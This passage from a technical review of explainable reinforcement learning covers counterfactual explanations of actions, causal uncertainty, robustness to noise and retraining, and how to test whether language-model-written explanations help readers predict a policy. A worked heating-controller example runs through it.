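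The certainty of exactly zero is suspicious, though. If the search used ten simulated runs, as in the smaller tasks, a state reached in even one of them should score at least 0.1. The zero may therefore be an error or a default value.

### Changing the actions instead of the state

Another way to ensure a counterfactual can happen is to keep the starting state and change what the agent does next. Saulières counts six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with an altered one. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) distinguishes research on finding the smallest change to a whole strategy from research on finding paths with at most $k$ different actions.

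*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* applies the idea to insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients and to the engines of a lunar lander. Given a recorded sequence of actions $a_i$, it looks for a sequence $a'_i$ that earns more reward and has the smallest distance

$$D = \sum_i \frac{|a_i - a'_i|}{|a_i| + \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In one example, slightly different insulin doses over an hour raise the reward from 12.8 to 13.7 at a distance of 1.13. Because the distance is relative, changes to small doses count heavily. If $\delta$ is 0.01, halving a dose of 0.1 units adds 0.45, while giving 0.05 units where the agent gave none adds 5.

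The method trains a new policy to maximise the reward minus a penalty for distance. This makes beating the original reward a preference rather than a requirement, so some generated sequences are no better than the recorded one. A test case counts as a success if at least one of ten generated sequences earns more than the recorded one. On the lunar lander, the success rate was 81% after training in one environment and 82% after training under three strengths of gravity.

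Running the original policy again succeeded in 61% and 50% of cases. There were only 12 test sequences, so the new method's lead amounts to two to four sequences. The original policy for the single environment had also trained for just 3,000 steps, very few for this task, which left plenty of room for improvement. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), a summary by one of the researchers, gives the success rate across both tasks as "over 50–80%".

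Success here means a better outcome rather than a changed action. The test doesn't measure what the original policy would do in another state. Gajcin makes a similar point about a self-driving car that crashes. If people learn that a lower speed would have avoided the crash, they learn something about the road, but not why the car drove so fast.

### Why data can't settle what would have happened

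Suppose the heating stayed off one night and a pipe froze. In past records, pipes froze on 10% of similar nights when the heating was off and 5% when it was on. Would turning the heating on have kept this pipe from freezing?

The records are consistent with different answers. Pipes may freeze despite the heating only on the worst of the nights when they would freeze without it. Then half of the pipes that froze with the heating off would also have frozen with it on, and heating would have saved this one with probability 50%. Or perhaps running the heating causes a different fault, which freezes pipes only on nights when they would not have frozen without it. Then heating would certainly have saved this one. Both possibilities fit the same 10% and 5% rates, and no amount of data can show which is right, because nobody can observe the same night with the heating both on and off.

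Many studies avoid the problem by assuming one causal model, usually the Gumbel-max model. It adds random noise to the log-probability of each outcome, picks the outcome with the highest total, and reuses the noise when the action changes. In the pipe example, this model gives 50%.

*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates a range instead, and allows for errors in the recorded probabilities. If the true risk of freezing is between 8% and 12% with the heating off and between 3% and 7% with it on, the chance that the pipe would have frozen even with the heating on could be as high as 87.5% (7/8). More data can reduce the uncertainty that comes from errors in the recorded probabilities.

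They then look for the fewest changes to a recorded sequence of actions that would have raised the expected return to a chosen target, even in the worst case. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode, uses the least favourable probabilities at each step, and keeps count of the changes remaining. In one grid-world example, changing a single action keeps most paths out of a fire, but none of them reach the goal. With two changes, more than 60% reach it, so the minimum number of changes depends on which outcome counts as success.

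The method that assumes the Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes required. In Frozen Lake, the policies it suggested had an average worst-case return of −4.8, compared with 34.6 for the robust method and 34.7 for the best possible policy.

In another experiment, Lally and colleagues estimated bounds on the return of a policy whose true value was 333. The average lower and upper bounds were 183 and 398 with 10,000 recorded paths, and 241 and 389 with a million. Even with the exact probabilities, the bounds were 249 and 387. More data would not close this remaining gap, which comes from not knowing the causal model.

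Even this range depends on assumptions. Counterfactual stability assumes that a different outcome can replace the observed one only if the new action makes it more likely relative to the observed one. Monotonicity assumes that seeing an outcome can't make that outcome less likely under a different action. For the pipe, using the original 10% and 5%, monotonicity means that the chance of freezing despite the heating is at least 5%, so the chance that heating would have saved it is between 50% and 95%, rather than between 50% and 100%. Both assumptions are reasonable, but data can't confirm them. Lally and colleagues warn that without them, the range often becomes too wide to be useful.

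### Sensor noise and policy updates

A counterfactual that is valid today may fail when a sensor misreads or an engineer retrains the controller. The nearest counterfactuals are the most fragile because they lie on the boundary between two actions. At $e = 0.5$, $d = 0.25$ and $p = 1$, the heating controller's margin is 0. If each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the heating stays off 27% of the time. At $e = 0.3$ and $d = 0.15$, it stays off about 81% of the time. This second state is more robust but farther from the original, with a summed distance of 1.05 instead of 0.75.

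Retraining has a similar effect. If the new controller gives the price a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, the margin at the nearest counterfactual rises to 0.1, so the heating stays on. At the more distant state the margin is −0.3, so the heating stays off.

Gajcin notes that researchers have studied both problems for classifiers, mostly by looking for counterfactuals that resemble the training data in the hope that these will be robust. RACCER's stochastic uncertainty covers chance events in the environment, but its simulations assume exact readings and a fixed policy. *RACCER* and the thesis include tests on agents trained for a tenth of the usual time, but they generate new counterfactuals for those agents instead of checking whether the old ones still hold.

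Both checks take little extra work once the counterfactuals exist. A tester can add realistic sensor errors to each counterfactual state, query the policy again and report how often it still chooses the changed action. After an update, the tester can query the new policy on the old counterfactual states. If some no longer produce the changed action, the explanations may still have been right about the old policy, but anyone still relying on them needs new ones.

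## Explanations in words, and whether a reader can predict the action from them

Most people who live with a heating controller would rather read a sentence than a list of scores or counterfactual states. Language models can now write that sentence from several kinds of input. Zhang and colleagues give the model a path through a decision tree. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) gives it the state, the action and an attribution score for each feature. Other researchers give it a recorded segment of an episode.

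Fluent text needs its own test because the model may be able to write it without using any of this material. The model has learned from its training text that heating comes on in cold rooms, so it could write "The heating is on because the room is cold" without any information about the controller.

### Predicting what the policy will do

One test is whether the explanation helps a reader predict the policy's actions. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a single state: given the state $s$ and an explanation, can the reader pick $\pi(s)$ from the possible actions? A harder version asks about states that the explanation didn't cover. Either way, the score means little without a comparison with readers who saw no explanation. If $c_i$ is 1 when the prediction for state $i$ is right and 0 otherwise,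 the gain over $n$ states is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(c_i^{\text{with}} - c_i^{\text{without}}\bigr)$$

Suppose a tester asks three groups of readers to predict what the heating controller will do in 100 new states. The first group sees no explanation and assumes that the heating comes on when the room is cold. The second reads "The heating is on because the room is cold", and the third reads "A cold room or a cold forecast is enough to turn the heating on".

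| New states | Number | Policy | No explanation | "Room" | "Room or forecast" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold room, mild forecast, $p = 1$ | 40 | Heats | Heats | Heats | Heats |
| Room on target, mild forecast, $p = 1$ | 40 | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Room on target, cold forecast, $p = 1$ | 10 | Heats | Off | Off | Heats |
| Cold room, cold forecast, $p = 3$ | 10 | Off | Heats | Heats | Heats |
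| Correct | | | 80% | 80% | 90% |

An accuracy of 80% looks respectable, but the "room" explanation contributed nothing to it.

Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 29 people, who predicted a simulated rescue robot's next move before and after reading an explanation. When a language model wrote the explanation from the decision-tree path, the odds of a correct prediction were 4 times as high as with no explanation (enough to raise accuracy from 50% to 80%, for example). The odds were 14 times as high as with text written from recorded states and actions, and 18 times as high as with a template that listed the tree's tests. The last two kinds of text therefore seem to have made predictions less accurate than no explanation did.

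### Leaked answers and prior knowledge

An explanation that begins "The controller is heating because..." already contains the answer if the reader has to predict the action in the same state. Asking about other states reduces this problem. Gyevnar and Towers note that the alternative, banning explanations from mentioning the action, rules out some useful explanations.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), which deals with language tasks, corrects for leaks instead. It counts an explanation as leaking if a reader can name the output from the explanation alone. It computes the gain for leaking and for non-leaking explanations, then averages the two. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, and readers are right half the time without any explanation. Leaking explanations raise their accuracy to 100%, and the others raise it to 60%. The unadjusted gain is 46 points, and the adjusted gain is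 (50 + 10)/2 = 30 points.

The correction works poorly when most explanations leak, a limitation described in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022). In the example, the 10-point gain depends on a single decision. Heavy leakage is also common, since an estimated 85% and 97% of human-written explanations leaked in the two datasets used in the 2020 paper.

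A reader's prior knowledge is harder to remove. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as readers to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier got wrong, so a reader that always gave the true label would score 50%. Readers that were given only the task description and the class names still scored above 70% on several datasets, which means they matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations raised scores little. For one classifier of professions, a method that described "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" scored exactly the same as one that used "Dentistry" and "teeth".

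Replacing the class names with "Class 0" and "Class 1" created a new leak, since the best "explanation" was now one that just named the class, for example by linking Class 0 to "surgeon". Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation in the test as a baseline, using more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong, and choosing unfamiliar tasks. Their readers were fairly small models that didn't reason before answering, so stronger models may make better use of explanations. For a controller, the equivalent of the classifier's mistakes would be states where the policy departs from common sense, like those in the last two rows of the heating table.

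The results for the rescue robots depended heavily on this choice. Some robots removed rubble as soon as they found it ("Rescue"), while others explored every room first ("Search"). Zhang and colleagues chose states where both behaviours lead to the same current action but different next ones, and asked GPT-4 to predict the next action. For Rescue robots, it was right 80% of the time with no information about the robot's behaviour and 85% with the tree path, a difference of one state in 20. For Search robots, the figures were 30% and 90%. GPT-4 tended to predict Rescue behaviour by default for a robot in a rescue task, so a test on Rescue robots alone would have shown almost no benefit from the explanations.

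The same experiment shows that a correct explanation can fail a prediction test. When a Rescue robot was about to complete a short-term goal, all the explanations written from the tree path were correct, but GPT-4 predicted the next action only 40% of the time, compared with 65% without the path. The path covers only the current action, and the robot's next action served a new goal.

Prior knowledge can produce a high prediction score without any explanation. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, gave language models an agent's recent states, actions and rewards and asked them to predict its next action. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, accuracy exceeded 75%, compared with 33% for random guessing among three actions. Lu and colleagues suspect that common knowledge about cars and hills helped,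 because accuracy was lower on harder tasks. Random guessing is also a weak baseline here, since repeating the agent's last action would often be right if the car accelerates in one direction for many steps.

For continuous actions, accuracy also depends on how the question is asked. GPT-3.5 was right 39% of the time when it had to choose which of ten ranges a pendulum's next torque would fall in, and 57% of the time when it predicted the torque itself and the testers worked out the range.

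### Scoring the text against an attribution

Belouadah and colleagues used no prediction test. They trained agents to balance a pole on a cart and to land a simulated spacecraft, then chose 15 states from each task. Language models received each state and action with integrated-gradients scores, a description of the task and a list of common reasoning errors. Experts rated the resulting explanations from 0 to 2 on two scales:

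- Soundness is whether the text describes the action's effects correctly and links them to the agent's goal.
- Fidelity is whether the text mentions the features with the highest attribution scores. An explanation with a soundness of 0 automatically gets 0 here too.

The table gives soundness and then fidelity for the spacecraft. "Revision" means the model criticised and rewrote its own text over four rounds, and "fine-tuning" means extra training on 500 examples from OpenAI's o1-preview.

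| Model | Prompt only | Revision | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.05, 1.02 | 1.84, 1.69 | 1.75, 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72, 0.72 | 1.22, 1.18 | 1.81, 1.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48, 0.48 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.90, 1.81 |

These models are now old, and the best one already had a perfect score in this study. The comparison of human and model judges is more useful. Three language models rated the spacecraft explanations, and the study used the majority rating. The abstract reports a weighted kappa (agreement beyond chance, with larger disagreements counting more) of 0.77 and a rank correlation of 0.88. The results table gives lower figures of 0.63 and 0.82 for soundness, and 0.61 and 0.77 for fidelity.

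The judges gave the same soundness rating as the experts for 76.3% of explanations. But the experts gave 148 of the 198 explanations a 2, so a judge that always answered 2 would have matched them 74.7% of the time. For fidelity, the judges matched the experts 72.2% of the time, and a constant answer would have matched them 70.7% of the time. The judges detected about two thirds of the unsound explanations, which a constant answer can't do, but they recognised only one of the 12 explanations that the experts rated 1 for soundness. Belouadah and colleagues found that the judges tended to give full marks to fluent text that was only partly right.

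The soundness scale also assumes that the agent acts sensibly. An explanation that the spacecraft fired an engine "to move away from the pad" scores 0 because it contradicts the goal. If a badly trained policy does steer away from the pad, the correct explanation still scores 0, while a false one that makes the policy look sensible may pass.

### When the attribution is wrong

A fidelity of 2 means that the text repeats the scores in the prompt. The text can still misdescribe the policy, because the scores themselves can be misleading, as earlier sections showed. Belouadah and colleagues call the attributions faithful but never query the policy to check the explanations.

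At $e = 1$, $d = 0.49$ and $p = 1$, the heating controller's gradient gives the forecast a score of 0, even though the forecast alone is enough to keep the heating on. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the same scores as the plain gradient, because $e$ is larger than $2d$ all along the line from the baseline to this state. A language model could correctly translate these scores as "The heating is on because the room is cold, despite the high price. The forecast played no part."

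This text deserves a perfect fidelity score, but a reader would wrongly predict from it that the heating turns off once the room reaches its target. A better language model would make the wording clearer but would not correct the error.

### Hiding the name of the task

Lunar Lander, the spacecraft task, appears in many tutorials, so a model may explain a crash from memory. *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, presented in August 2026) tested this by disguising the task. The researchers collected 44 failures from Lunar Lander and 47 from Frozen Lake, and asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 to explain each one. For Lunar Lander, the models received the last 50 steps of the episode. A short prompt gave little background, and a long one added the environment's documentation. This produced 546 explanations.

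The disguised version omitted every mention of Lunar Lander and reversed the state representation, which gave another 132 explanations. GPT-5 rated all the explanations on six qualities, including correctness, which it judged against a human-written explanation. One of the researchers reviewed the ratings and found them mostly reliable.

Correctness fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 when the name was hidden, but rose for DeepSeek-R1. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the first two models had drawn on memorised knowledge. Their explanations also became more concise, and their helpfulness ratings held steady or improved despite the fall in correctness. This is a good reason not to rely on helpfulness ratings instead of checking the facts.

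Correctness may also have dropped because removing the name took away useful information, such as the kind of craft and what counts as a crash. Using that information isn't a fault. Changing the rules would be a stronger test. If the left and right engines swapped effects, a model that relied on memory would describe the wrong effect, while one that used the recorded steps could detect the swap. Because the differences were modest, Suntharamoorthy and colleagues suspect that their disguise was too weak.

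They measure stability by the change in ratings between the short and long prompts. The short prompt did better on every quality, but the differences in correctness, helpfulness, relevance and coherence were small. Similar ratings don't show that the explanations stayed the same, because an explanation that cites the craft's tilt under one prompt could get the same rating as one that cites its speed under the other.

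The study also includes the question of why the agent failed, which is different from why the policy chose its actions. "It hit the ground while tilted" can correctly explain the failure without explaining why the policy chose the actions that led to it.

### Checking the claims on the policy

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Ericsson Research, converts explanations written by a language model into explicit rules that a program can test. The rules performed satisfactorily on some tasks. A tester can also compare such rules with the policy, as with any other surrogate. For example, "A cold room or a cold forecast is enough" becomes a rule that agrees with the heating controller in 90 of the 100 states above. The conversion can add errors, because a person or program has to choose a threshold for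 "cold".

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses attributions and surrogates to suggest claims, then runs the model itself to check each one. For example, a single query would refute the claim that the heating goes off when the room reaches its target. The paper cautions that passing this check doesn't show that a claim identifies a unique cause or a general rule.

A program that can try every input can determine exactly whether an explanation predicts the action. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) does this for access policies, which decide requests such as sending a file to an outside address. Language models had to find a minimal explanation, like those that formal methods find for neural networks. When they could query the policy, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 58% of 120 cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 50% and Gemini Flash-Lite in 16%. These policies aren't learned controllers, but the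 same scoring would work for any controller with few enough states.

Industrial examples are still rare. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains a controller that runs two pumps to keep water in two of four connected tanks at set levels. The system picks a tool for each question, such as SHAP scores or a simulation of different actions, and a language model describes the result. With GPT-4.1, it picked the right tool for about 97% of 90 questions. The researchers judged the explanations themselves only qualitatively.

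One explanation was that pump 1 responded mainly to the error in tank 2, the gap between its water level and its target. The explanation came from SHAP scores, but a tester could check it directly by changing the target for tank 2. This is a realistic edit because it changes the error without changing any water level. If pump 1's voltage hardly changes, or changes more when the target for tank 1 changes by the same amount, the explanation is wrong.

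Robots that write out their reasoning before they act need a different check, because the text may help produce the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which a tester can assess from the recorded text and actions, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the text to influence the action. To show mechanistic faithfulness, a tester must alter a step of the reasoning and check whether the action changes accordingly.

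### Measuring what people can do

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers rely too much on asking people whether they trust, understand or like an explanation. The answers are opinions and can depend on who takes part and how the questions are worded. Gyevnar and Towers would rather measure what people can do with an explanation, such as predict the next action, identify the agent's goal, find a change that would alter the action, or complete a task alongside the agent. They would keep ratings as a supplement, partly to check whether people's confidence matches their accuracy.

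*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 100 people could identify a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal from an explanation. There were four agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. Participants chose from these four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

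| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt that they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, although the sentence helped them little, if at all. Those who were "very confident" after reading it were right only 20.8% of the time. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' participants had no significant preference between text written from the tree path and text written from recorded actions, even though the first led to far better predictions.

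Objective scores can also mislead. Much of the reward forecast's success came from the agent that tried to lose a life. It was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign. Accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%. With the one-sentence description, people chose "survive" for 36% of all answers, which helped them score 46.5% on the agent whose goal was survival. SARFA's result is also weak evidence against its maps, because they are meant to explain a single action rather than a goal.

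Zhang and colleagues argue that an explanation can simplify as long as it is faithful enough to be useful for its purpose and audience, much as people can predict what a pet will do without knowing how its brain works. Their results support this to some extent, since the template that listed the tree's tests most literally helped people least.

An average prediction score can't show whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use. The explanation "A cold room or a cold forecast is enough" leaves out the price, and all ten of its errors occur when electricity is expensive. A resident can safely use it to predict whether the house will be warm on an ordinary evening, but an engineer who relies on it to plan for price spikes will be wrong every time. The test for that engineer therefore has to use expensive evenings.
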